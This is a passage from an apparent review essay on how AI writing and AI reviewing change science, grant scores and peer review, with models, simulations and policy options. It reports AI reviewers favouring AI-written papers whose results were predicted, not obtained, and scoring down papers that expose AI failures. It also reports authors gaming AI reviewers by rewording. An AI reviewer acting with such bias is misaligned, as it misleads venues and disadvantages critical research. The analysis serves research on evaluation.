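Papers give a longer record than proposals. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it found 310,957.

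Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. When the researchers mapped papers by meaning, the region covered by a sample of AI papers was 4.63% smaller in diameter than the region covered by a sample of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many scientists were working on questions related to the same popular result without building on one another's work.

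"AI" here mostly means older machine learning used to analyse data, such as programs that classify images. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used it most where data were plentiful, while a topic's priority for funders made almost no difference. This suggests that AI's need for data, rather than evaluators' preferences, shaped where scientists used it. Career incentives may still have played a part. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, argues that universities and funders already reward scientists for safe, steady output, and that AI helps them produce more of it.

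Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but their comparison of AI papers with other papers does not establish this. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and adding a small group of similar papers to a field narrows it only if scientists leave other topics to write them. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, also found AI-based research concentrated in fewer topics, using a different method and a far larger collection of works, but they too compared AI research with the rest.

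*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares all papers from before and after 2022 and finds more mixed results. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since long before ChatGPT. In the health and life sciences, diversity fell faster after 2022, though much of the similarity between papers came from their format rather than their topics.

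*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that individual scientists spread their papers over more fields after 2022, and that papers in major fields became more evenly distributed across more than 3,000 topics. This doesn't directly contradict Hao and colleagues, because papers within each topic could still have become more alike. But it makes it harder to argue that science is narrowing in general.

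AI tools can also draw scientists towards neglected subjects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The study found that after AlphaFold2 was introduced, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on those with known structures. This supports Hao and colleagues' explanation, because AlphaFold2 supplied data where there had been none.

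*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) had AI agents generate ideas from published papers in many research areas, and found that the ideas did little to extend the range of existing work. If many scientists took up such ideas, their topics could converge even if every reviewer were human.

### Score compression in European fellowships

Scores show the clearest recent change in evaluation records. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships are a large EU scheme for early-career researchers. Reviewers score proposals out of 100 and reject those below 70. In *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula (2026) report that about 5% of proposals scored below 70 in the 2025 call, down from about 20% in previous years.

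Scores also bunched together at the top. In the main physics competition in 2019, 18.5% of proposals scored 90 or more and the cut-off for funding was 91.4, according to European Commission figures. The cut-off was 92.8 in 2023, according to the Spanish site Horizonte Europa (2024). In 2025, 51% of physics proposals scored 90 or more and the cut-off was 97. *Hypercompetition, score compression and AI co-authorship* (Kamerlin, 2026) describes a postdoc who scored 96.4 and didn't make the reserve list.

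Compression alone doesn't make decisions random. If the gaps between proposals and the errors in their scores all shrank by the same proportion, the ranking would be just as reliable. Chance takes over when the real differences shrink and the errors don't. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a proposal that deserves $d$ more points than its rival gets the higher score with probability

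$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error of 3 points, a proposal that deserves 6 more points comes out ahead 92% of the time. If compression reduces its lead to 1 point, that falls to 59%, not much better than a coin toss.

Many applicants now score close enough to the cut-off for such errors to affect the outcome. In physics in 2025, about 12% of proposals scored at least 95 but below the cut-off of 97, a larger share than won fellowships. An applicant could miss out on the fellowship because one reviewer mildly criticised the training plan.

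The compression of scores also changes which criteria matter. Kamerlin notes that only half of the fellowship score is for excellence, and that even this half covers matters such as supervision and training. With a short prompt, Kamerlin got Gemini 3 to write a detailed draft of a section on how the fellow and the host would share knowledge. If AI raises everyone's text on these points to nearly full marks, the points will no longer separate applicants, whatever their stated weight. The research plan could then decide more cases, but scores for excellence have bunched together too. A total of 97 requires at least 94% for excellence.

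Applicants then have less reason to improve a good proposal and more reason to submit again. Munger makes this point in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* by comparing applications to lottery tickets.

### What caused the compression

Bulla and Mikula blame AI-assisted writing, which they say separates a proposal's form from its scientific substance. The timing only partly supports this explanation. According to Munger's account of their data, scores were steady from 2018 to 2024 and jumped in 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Improvements in the models could explain the delay, but other things had also changed by then.

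Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* reports that applications to the scheme rose by 64% in a year and the success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%. The Commission attributes the increase in applications to researchers based outside the EU. Extra competition raises the cut-off even if scores stay the same, but it explains only a small part of the rise in the cut-off. If the scheme had funded 16.4% of the physics proposals in 2025, the cut-off would still have been between 95 and 96.

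The new applicants may have been stronger, or the reviewers more generous. Some reviewers may also have used AI, and several of the models in the controlled comparisons gave high scores that varied little. In an analysis covered by Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon say it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" how much AI use explains the changes in the number and quality of applications.

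Funders had trouble telling the top proposals apart before language models were common. In interviews for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, a reviewer for a scheme that funded 6% of its applicants said at least 25% deserved funding. The study found that applications had become more alike as scientists learned to address the same criteria. Published criteria can therefore make applications more alike even when people write and review them.

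### Separating AI writing from AI evaluation

AI writing and AI evaluation could change the record of proposals in the same way. If proposals become more conventional over five years, chatbots may be suggesting familiar ideas to applicants, or applicants may be choosing safer projects because they expect an AI to judge them. If only the funded proposals become more conventional, AI evaluators may be selecting them, or human reviewers may be selecting them because they like the way AI-written proposals read.

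Official rules don't fully establish whether reviewers used AI. The European Research Council, another large funder, doesn't let reviewers use AI to summarise proposals, assess their merit or draft evaluations (ERC, 2026). But some ICML reviewers used AI despite a ban. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, AI judges gave AI-written research plans higher scores. If some NIH reviewers secretly used AI too, this could explain part of the advantage that Qian and colleagues found.

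To isolate the evaluator's effect, a funder could introduce AI scoring in a random half of its programmes and keep human scoring in the rest. It would have to announce the change before applicants chose their projects, and set the same rules on AI writing in both halves. Researchers would then compare how much the proposals changed in each half:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{AI scoring}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{human scoring}}$$

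If proposals' average distance from recently funded work fell by 6% under AI scoring and 4% under human scoring, the effect of AI scoring would be about 2 percentage points. The spread of writing tools would affect both groups, so it would cancel out in the comparison.

Researchers studying this effect would need the rejected proposals as well as the funded ones. A change across all submissions would mean that applicants had adapted or that different people had applied. Following the same investigators over time would help distinguish between these explanations. A change only among funded proposals would mean that the evaluators had selected differently, which can happen without applicants adapting.

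Such a study would need about 1,000 proposals in each half, both before and after the change, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect on Qian and colleagues' 0–100 ranking, applied across both halves. Detecting a two-point effect would take about 6,500. The real numbers would be higher, because these figures treat proposals as independent and those in the same programme are not.

Without random assignment, researchers could compare a funder that adopts AI scoring on a known date with one that still prohibits it. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reports that UKRI plans to use AI to help its panels decide faster, which may provide such a date. The European Research Council could serve as the comparison. But the two fund different mixes of research, and if UKRI used AI only for administration, its applicants would have no AI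 scoring to adapt to.

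## Models of research communities over time

Language models have written reviews for only a few years, too short a time to show whether those reviews change a field. Models of research communities can simulate generations of researchers. They cover the last step in the chain, where a field's mix of work changes, and the shorter route to that step, where some kinds of work spread because the people who do them succeed. Their predictions depend on assumptions that researchers have mostly not measured.

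### How weak methods spread

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled 100 labs that test hypotheses, 10% of which are true. In the main version, every lab detects 80% of true hypotheses. Labs differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100. Effort takes time, so careful labs run fewer studies. Labs can publish every new positive result but no new negative ones.

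With effort $e$ and a detection rate of $W$, a lab's false-positive rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)e}$$

and its chance of starting a study in each period is $1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$. The table shows what these formulas imply for three labs over 100 periods.

| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | Papers published | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
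| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In each period an old lab closes, and a new one copies the methods of a successful lab with small random changes. Labs that happen to take less care publish more, so more new labs copy them, even though nobody in the model cheats or tries to publish more. All labs start with an effort of 75, and over time effort falls until most published findings are false.

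Replication slowed this decline but didn't stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a new finding. Such a penalty can make careful labs more successful on average. But the most successful labs are careless ones whose errors nobody happened to catch, and other labs copy them.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports that an independent rebuild of the model gave the same main result. The rebuild also exposed a coding error in the original, which had affected only how often labs chose to do replications.

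Real studies fit the model's prediction that weak methods persist. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences. Power to detect small effects averaged 24% and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite repeated calls for larger studies. Researchers may also have lacked the money to run them. In a related model by Higginson and Munafò, summarised in *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, research groups do best by pursuing novel results with studies that have only 10–40% power.

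### The case for more weight on soundness

Careless labs succeed in this model because those who reward them can't see how careless they are. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, added a funder that can see each lab's false-positive rate. False discoveries stayed rare when the funder gave each grant to the applicant with the lowest rate, at least if grants were small enough that labs had to keep applying. False discoveries came to dominate when it chose applicants by publication record or at random.

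The funder did not have to be very strict. Giving about 20% of grants to the most rigorous labs and the rest at random helped considerably. A lottery that excluded only labs with false-positive rates of 30% or more often cut false discoveries by 60%. If AI reviewers can tell strong methods from weak ones, their emphasis on soundness could therefore improve science, even if no scientist consciously responds to it.

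Better journal reviewers helped much less in the same model. They blocked wrong results with some probability, but labs' methods still got worse unless that probability was close to 100%. For example, out of 100 studies, a careful lab with a 5% false-positive rate gets 8 true positives and 4.5 false ones, while a careless lab with a 50% rate gets 8 true positives and 45 false ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the false results, the careful lab publishes about 9 papers and the careless lab 17. The careless lab publishes more unless reviewers catch every false result, because a rejected false result leaves it no worse off than if it had never found one.

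An evaluator that rejected papers for weak methods, whether or not their results were true, would change this, because the careless lab would lose true results as well as false ones. With the same numbers, the careless lab would publish less than the careful lab if the evaluator rejected more than 76% of its papers and accepted all of the careful lab's. For a lab with a 20% false-positive rate, the threshold is 52%, though its weaknesses would presumably be harder to spot. Both thresholds would be higher if they accounted for the time that careful work takes.

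AAAI's system caught about three-quarters of the correctness and evaluation flaws that its developers had planted in papers, but real weaknesses may be harder to see. In a study cited by *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested how well an auditor could detect hidden flaws in research by AI systems. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone (guessing would give about 50%) and 81.5% of the time with records of how the systems had done the work. An AI reviewer that sees only the paper may therefore be unable to reverse the selection of weak methods.

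Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that funding rigorous research has drawbacks. Labs in their model published fewer papers, authors could learn to game automated assessments, and the most rigorous science "may also be desperately uninteresting". Their model can't measure that last drawback because it treats every true finding as equally valuable. It is a good argument for giving soundness more weight in fields with many false findings, but not in fields whose main problem is unambitious research.

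### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Unlike those models, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (November 2026) lets reviewers change how they work. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and exploratory work, which reviewers may not appreciate. Reviewers choose between careful assessment, which checks a paper's important claims, and proxy assessment, which relies on easily checked signs of quality such as polish or a familiar structure. Both people and AI systems can do either kind of reviewing.

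In the paper's main example, an acceptance is worth 1 to the author. An acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1 to produce and an exploratory one costs 0.2. Careful assessment accepts 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and proxy assessment does the reverse. If $y$ is the share of reviews that use proxy assessment, an author who chooses acceptance-oriented work gains

$$D_A = -0.1 + 0.4y$$

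compared with exploratory work. When every review is careful, exploratory work pays 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 and acceptance-oriented work pays 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. When every review uses proxies, acceptance-oriented work pays 0.3 more. The two pay the same when $y$ is 0.25.

Proxy assessment saves reviewers time, and the model assumes that acceptance-oriented authors add to reviewers' workload, which makes the saving more attractive. If $x$ is the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work, a reviewer who chooses proxy assessment gains

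$$D_R = -0.2 + 0.4x$$

compared with careful assessment. The threshold here is 0.5.

In each group, the more rewarding practice spreads. A community that starts below both thresholds ends up with only exploratory work and careful reviews, and one that starts above both ends up with only acceptance-oriented work and proxy reviews. Both outcomes are stable because anyone who switches alone does worse. If a community starts above only one threshold, the result depends on its exact starting point and on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. Acceptance-oriented work can become more rewarding than exploratory work while almost three-quarters of reviews are still careful.

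The model scores scientific value separately from acceptance, with 1 for an accepted exploratory paper and 0.6 for an acceptance-oriented one. Accepted value per submission is 0.65 in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the proxy outcome. The acceptance rate is 65% in both outcomes, so publication counts would not show the loss.

None of these inputs comes from data, and the ranking of the two outcomes depends on them. If an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 1.2, the proxy outcome yields 0.78 and becomes the better one, even though nobody's behaviour changes. That could happen in a field with plenty of bold claims and too few replications, if reviewers reward replication.

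The assumed acceptance rates matter just as much. The careful outcome is stable only if careful reviewers accept exploratory papers more than 10 percentage points more often than acceptance-oriented ones, because producing an exploratory paper reduces an author's payoff by 0.1 more. Boudreau and colleagues found that human evaluators marked down the most novel proposals. If careful reviewers in a field do the same, authors there already have more reason to do acceptance-oriented work, and there would be less exploratory work for AI reviewing to displace.

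Faster writing can shift authors towards acceptance-oriented papers even if reviewing doesn't get worse. An author who can produce at least 29% more acceptance-oriented papers than exploratory ones in the same time does better by writing them, even when every review is careful. If authors can produce twice as many, the community moves to the proxy outcome. Total accepted value per researcher is then 0.78, which is more than in the careful outcome, although each paper is worth less.

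That calculation assumes the venue can accept every paper its reviewers like. In a version where it can accept at most 30% of submissions, a community that starts close to the careful outcome keeps its careful reviewers, but a quarter of its authors do acceptance-oriented work.

Scores could also look healthy while authors' incentives get worse. You and colleagues, whose model of a single researcher appeared earlier, also calculate how closely scores follow papers' real value. If reviewers check a share $q$ of papers, and $n$ is the ratio of noise in their superficial judgments to real variation between papers, the correlation is

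$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-q)^2 n}}$$

When noise and real variation are equal ($n = 1$), the correlation is still 0.78 even if reviewers check only 20% of papers. In the earlier example, authors stopped making any real effort at that level of checking.

### One reviewer used everywhere

When several people judge a paper, their errors partly cancel out. Suppose each human reviewer wrongly rejects 30% of good papers, independently of the others, while an AI reviewer wrongly rejects 25%. Three human reviewers who decide by majority vote will reject about 22% of good papers. Three copies of the AI that make identical mistakes will still reject 25%, so the human panel does better even though each member does worse than the AI.

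Authors can also resubmit rejected papers. If a good paper goes to three venues with one human reviewer each, all three will reject it about 3% of the time. If the venues all use the same AI, all three will reject it 25% of the time.

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studied hiring and showed that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions across employers even when it judges individual cases more accurately. In science, an unusual project might eventually find a human reviewer who likes it, but it would keep failing if every venue used the same AI and that AI undervalued it. Scientists would then have a strong reason to avoid that kind of work.

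Human reviewers' errors cancel out only to the extent that they differ. If most of them mark down highly novel work, adding more reviewers to a panel won't correct that bias.

AI models also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so better models may not solve the problem. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) studied ten model families used for hiring. Post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, made models agree more about applicants' quality and increased the share of applicants whom every model rejected.

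Baumann and colleagues found that AI peer reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Agreement alone doesn't prove that reviewers share errors, since two perfect reviewers would agree completely. Baumann and colleagues also compared human and AI-generated reviews of 8,015 ICLR papers. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. That gap may partly arise because only a fifth of the conference's reviews were AI-generated, so the human averages usually drew on more reviews.

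Venues could combine several models instead of relying on one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if every employer used the same well-designed combination of algorithms, they could do at least as well as employers who each used a different one. How much a combination helps depends on how far the errors overlap. If each reviewer's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the average of $k$ reviewers has error variance

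$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of three independent reviewers cuts the variance by two-thirds. If the correlation between reviewers is 0.5, averaging three scores cuts it by one-third, and no number of reviewers can cut it by more than half.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk, based on the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market. It leaves other models open. Research may differ from hiring because variety itself is valuable. Nobody knows in advance which approach to a problem will work, so a field can gain from funding several, including some that most reviewers think are wrong.

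### Simulated conferences

Researchers have also simulated conferences using real papers. *Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, presented at the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, used data from a large computer science conference and varied the share of AI reviewers on the simulated panels. As that share rose, panels made more positive decisions, and the accepted papers shifted from foundational and critical topics towards application-focused ones.

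This is the most direct evidence that AI reviewers could change a field's mix of topics even if no author adapts. The abstract gives the direction of the shift but not its size. The AI reviewers' greater positivity may also depend on which models were used, since newer ones are often harsher.

A second simulation, *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), also suggests that AI review disadvantages critical work. It had AI reviewers judge 100 human-written ICLR papers and 100 AI-written papers on matching topics. The current version uses GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Papers that expose failures, risks or biases of AI systems scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower, on a 10-point scale, than papers on new methods that had received the same scores from human reviewers.

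Authors could not easily fix this by revising. After five rounds of revision based on AI reviews, the average score of such papers fell with two of the reviewers and barely changed with the third. Li and colleagues noticed these papers because they kept getting low scores, so chance may have exaggerated the pattern.

This preference differs from an emphasis on soundness, because a careful audit of a model's failures can be sound and still lose points. But the AI-written papers, whose tone stayed positive throughout, scored higher when their abstracts used more negative keywords. Authors might therefore be able to keep a critical topic and describe it in a more positive tone.

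The AI reviewers also scored AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human-written ones and accepted 9 to 24 percentage points more of them. The AI system that wrote the papers predicted its results without running any full experiments, and Li and colleagues capped its claimed improvements at those in the matching human papers. The AI reviewers thus favoured papers reporting results that nobody had obtained, though human reviewers working from the text alone might also have failed to notice that the results were predicted.

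In blind comparisons of 15 pairs of papers, people preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgments and the AI-written paper in 33%. Li and colleagues chose the pairs in which AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper, so this test probably exaggerates the disagreement between people and AI reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also cites a study by Sharma, Joachims and Dean of more than 125,000 pairings of papers and reviews. In that study, AI-assisted reviews appeared to favour AI-assisted papers, but differences in quality explained the effect.

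Authors cannot choose their next topic in either simulated conference, so the simulations test whether AI reviewers would select different work, but not whether scientists would change what they work on.

### What the models assume and what researchers have measured

Few measurements correspond directly to the models' inputs. For example, the 0.4 in the payoff equation describes how much proxy reviewing increases the rewards of acceptance-oriented work. The closest evidence may be Machado's 2026 study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, which *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites. Human reviewers were more likely to select the proposals that people rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. This fits the model's assumption that a change of reviewer can remove the advantage of exploratory work. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and a novel proposal isn't necessarily an exploratory one.

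The 0.4 in the reviewers' equation is harder to support. At ICLR 2026, about 18,000 reviewers wrote 76,000 reviews, or roughly four each. These figures show the reviewers' workload, but not whether they would have checked papers more carefully if they had fewer to review. The effect could even be the opposite of what the model assumes, if papers written to get accepted follow familiar formats and are quicker to check.

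| Assumption | Closest measurement | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful labs publish more, and new labs copy them | Statistical power stayed low for five decades | How much care slows a lab down, and how closely new labs copy successful ones |
| Proxy reviewing favours acceptance-oriented work | Rewording alone raised some AI scores, and GPT-4o did not favour novel proposals | How often each kind of reviewing accepts each kind of research |
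| Acceptance-oriented work leads reviewers to check less | Large workloads and widespread AI use | How reviewers' checking changes with their workload |
| Acceptance-oriented papers are worth less to science | No direct measurement | The long-term value of each kind of work |
| AI reviewers repeat each other's errors | AI scores correlate at 0.49 | How much of that agreement is shared error |

In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 230 papers and institutional records. There is good evidence that AI produces and reviews research at scale and that authors can manipulate AI reviewers, but much less evidence on how people adapt after venues change their rules, or on how today's papers and reviews shape later research.

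The models also give little indication of how quickly a field would change. A period in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation and a unit of time in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* have no fixed length in years, so a field could take anywhere from one conference cycle to a generation of scientists to move between the two outcomes.

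## Rules and review designs that change the incentive

In the models, a field's future depends on how carefully reviewers check papers and whether they all have the same preferences. Conferences, journals and funders have some control over both, but so far most of their rules concern whether reviewers may use AI at all.

### Current rules

NIH has banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques since June 2023. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) gives confidentiality as the reason, since nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends or stores a proposal. NIH (2026) repeated the ban in May. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) raises the same worry but bars only tools that NSF has not approved. Taylor's *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (2023) reports that NSF had approved none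 at that time.

The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to delegate their judgement, even to a secure tool that keeps proposals confidential. A reviewer who runs a model on their own computer still may not ask it to summarise a proposal, assess its novelty or check whether the review has missed anything important.

Conferences tend to allow more. For its 2026 meeting, ICML let authors choose whether reviewers could use AI on their paper. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use AI to disclose it and to file their own original assessment alongside the review. Lu and colleagues compiled the journal rules in force on 30 September 2026 and found that they vary widely. *Contemporary Accounting Research* bans AI outright, while the *Journal of Finance* lets referees use it to draft reports.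 The table includes the policy of Elsevier, a large journal publisher.

| Organisation | What reviewers may do with AI | What they may not do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Use accessibility technology, by exception | Analyse applications or write critiques |
| NSF | Give AI tools public information | Upload proposals or reviews to unapproved tools |
| ERC | Polish a review, search for background | Summarise or assess a proposal, draft a review |
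| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Ask about the paper, find related work, polish a review | Summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, write the review |
| ICLR | Get limited help with writing, with disclosure | Write the original assessment |
| Elsevier | Improve language, search the literature, with disclosure | Upload any part of a manuscript |

If every reviewer obeyed these rules, AI would have little direct influence on decisions, and authors would have little reason to adapt to what it rates highly. But more than a fifth of the surveyed ICML reviewers under a ban admitted breaking it. This means AI still influences some reviews, and neither the venue nor the authors know which model or prompt was used. ICLR's organisers can at least compare a reviewer's original assessment with the final review, though a reviewer could have a model write both.

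### AI for soundness, people for significance

Lu and colleagues recommend that a model do the technical check and people judge the contribution, which would keep the model's ratings of novelty and significance out of decisions. In their finance sample, GPT-4o's correctness score alone predicted publication better than its overall score did (0.092 against 0.072 on a rough measure of fit). With GPT-5 the gap was much smaller (0.086 against 0.080), so the case for ignoring a newer model's overall score is weaker.

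Dividing the work this way would still change authors' incentives, even if nobody decided that soundness should count for more. Suppose human reviewers care equally about soundness and novelty, and their impressions reflect 40% of any real difference in either. If an AI check raises that to 80% for soundness, the effective weights on soundness and novelty move from 50/50 to 67/33. In the worked example with square-root returns, authors would then put 80% of their effort into soundness.

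A venue can limit an AI reviewer's influence on what scientists work on by making soundness a pass-or-fail requirement, or by running the AI check late in the review process. The economics journal *Econometrica* uses its AI tool to find technical problems and unclear writing in papers it has already conditionally accepted. Authors still have a reason to get their proofs right, but the tool has little influence on which papers are conditionally accepted. However, when the check comes late, referees may spend weeks on a paper before anyone finds a disqualifying error.

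Another option is for human reviewers to give novelty more weight. The Humboldt Foundation, a German funder, reports in *The use of generative AI* (2025) that AI systems in its own tests could not independently write a convincing proposal that met its standards for originality. It now tries to get its selection committees to look harder at applicants' creativity. Newer models may do better on such tests. Asking a committee to care more about originality raises $v$ but not $r$, so it helps only if the committee can recognise original work.

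### Reports without scores

AAAI left scores out of its AI reviews, so nobody could simply average an AI score with the human ones. This reduces the influence of the AI's criteria on the decision but doesn't eliminate it, since some committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

When reviewers see an AI assessment may matter as much as the score it gives. According to work by Gans that Lu and colleagues cite, the way editors share an AI assessment with referees determines whether it adds information or only repeats the model's blind spots. A venue could show reviewers the AI report only after they had submitted their own scores, and then let them revise. The organisers would then have a record of which criticisms changed reviewers' minds. But reviewers who have already committed to a score may dismiss a serious error that the AI found.

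### Separate scores and a formula

A venue could have an AI score each criterion separately and combine the scores with a fixed formula, so that the model no longer determines each criterion's weight. Models seem able to score the criteria separately. In Lu and colleagues' finance sample, GPT-4o's scores for correctness had almost no correlation with its scores for originality (0.05) or significance (−0.08). The criterion scores from NIH's human reviewers were much more closely correlated.

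Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega (2026), in *AI as a Tool to Counteract Anti-Innovative Scientific Systems*, see separate scores as a way to protect unusual work. An editor could flag a manuscript with incomplete evidence but a very original idea as "high-risk, high-reward", whereas a single overall score might have led to its rejection.

A formula sets the weight of each criterion, $v$, but doesn't make the scores more informative, so it leaves $r$ unchanged. If it gave a weight of 40% to originality scores as uninformative as GPT-4o's, luck and bold claims would have more influence on the outcome. A venue would do better to use human scores for originality until it has evidence that a model's scores are informative.

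People may also ignore the formula, as many reviewers did at AAAI in 2013. NIH is moving away from numerical rules. Under a strategy announced in November 2025, its institutes weigh reviews against their priorities and budgets instead of relying on score cut-offs, which NIH says "over-emphasize numerical scores".

### Publishing the weights

If the weights of review criteria aren't published, authors can respond only to what they guess the weights to be. People in Goergen and colleagues' experiments guessed that an AI would favour analytical applicants. Publishing the weights would correct such mistakes and help newcomers, who have not sat on a panel and learned what its members favour.

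Exact scores help in a similar way. In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) objects to NIH's plan to give applicants only a broad category. The "Competitive" category, from the 26th to the 50th percentile, would group proposals that narrowly missed funding with ones that needed a complete redesign. Early-career researchers may rely on that difference when deciding whether to resubmit or change direction. Marcum wants NIH to publish full scores for every application, funded or not. Outsiders could then estimate the weight reviewers give each criterion, as Eblen and colleagues did for NIH's old criteria, and check whether the agency favours a narrow range of ideas.

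Telling authors how an AI reviewer weights its criteria risks encouraging them to target the score. Italian professors responded to citation thresholds by citing themselves more, which they could do without doing better research. But if real work is the easiest way to raise a score, telling authors the weights is harmless and may be useful.

Publishing the weight given to each criterion has a different effect from publishing the model and its prompt. An author who knows that soundness counts for 60% has a reason to run a better experiment. An author with access to the venue's exact AI reviewer could try twenty versions of the abstract and submit the one that scores highest. Partly for this reason, Lu and colleagues advise journals to keep the model and prompt under their own control. Secrecy gives limited protection because authors can practise on models from other companies, which make many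 of the same criticisms.

### The venue's own AI

When reviewers choose their own tools, a paper's treatment depends on which model its reviewers use and what they ask it. A venue that supplies the AI can choose which criteria the AI applies and test it beforehand.

NeurIPS set up a trial of this in 2026, with a custom AI interface inside its reviewing system. For each paper, the organisers randomly assigned a participating reviewer to work without AI, to use the interface with minimal guidance, or to use it with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assessed the reviews without knowing which kind they were reading. The system logs everything reviewers type and the model's replies, so the organisers should be able to see whether reviewers ask for a verdict or only for help with wording. Detectors of AI text can't reliably distinguish these two uses. But only volunteers take part, and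 reviewers who want a model to do their job may not agree to have their conversations recorded.

A single official model also gives every author the same target. Work that it undervalues will do badly across the whole conference, and an update to the model could change the standards from one year to the next.

### Several different models

Using several models should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks on decisions and give authors less reason to learn them. But averaging would not remove a tendency that all the models share, such as favouring papers with extra control experiments.

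Averaging rankings across models can also weaken the contribution of the one model that recognises good work. In Guo's test, Gemini 4 Argon ranked prize-winning papers 19 percentile points above ordinary submissions. Averaging its rankings with those of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol would cut that lead to about 8 points. A venue should therefore test each model on papers of known quality, and choose models for how well they identify good work as well as for their variety.

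A conference could instead pick one model at random for each paper. Authors would find it harder to write for a particular model, but acceptance would depend more on luck, especially if some models scored papers lower than others did. Having each model rank the papers it reviewed would remove most of that difference.

### Human audits

Careful human audits of some papers affect whether scientists improve their work or its appearance. Suppose an honest paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, and exaggerating its evidence raises that to 35%. If auditors catch and reject every exaggerated paper they examine, they need to audit one paper in seven to remove this advantage. If they catch only a quarter, the share of planted weaknesses that human reviewers found in the experiment described at the start, they need to audit 57% of papers.

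Auditors would probably catch more if they could see the data, code and laboratory records. Harsher penalties would also reduce the number of audits needed. ICLR already warns reviewers that it may reject all their own papers if they misrepresent their use of AI. A similar penalty for authors who exaggerate would be hard to apply fairly, because an exaggerated claim is often an honest opinion.

Audits matter most where an AI works as the first filter, because nobody else reads what it rejects. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with a simple rule based on hand-picked keywords. Both screened 959 proposals to a national programme in India for fit with the call. Of the 323 proposals that the selection committee kept, the language model would have excluded 175 and the keyword rule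 68.

In all, the model would have rejected 715 proposals, about a quarter of which the committee wanted. An audit of 50 random rejections would have found about 12 wanted proposals, enough to show that the filter was unsafe. The comparison may favour the keyword rule, because people had written its word lists for this call. The researchers had also set the model up to exclude proposals conservatively, and the filters judged fit rather than soundness or novelty. The study is still a good reason not to let an untested model decide which proposals people read.

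### Lotteries and money for exploration

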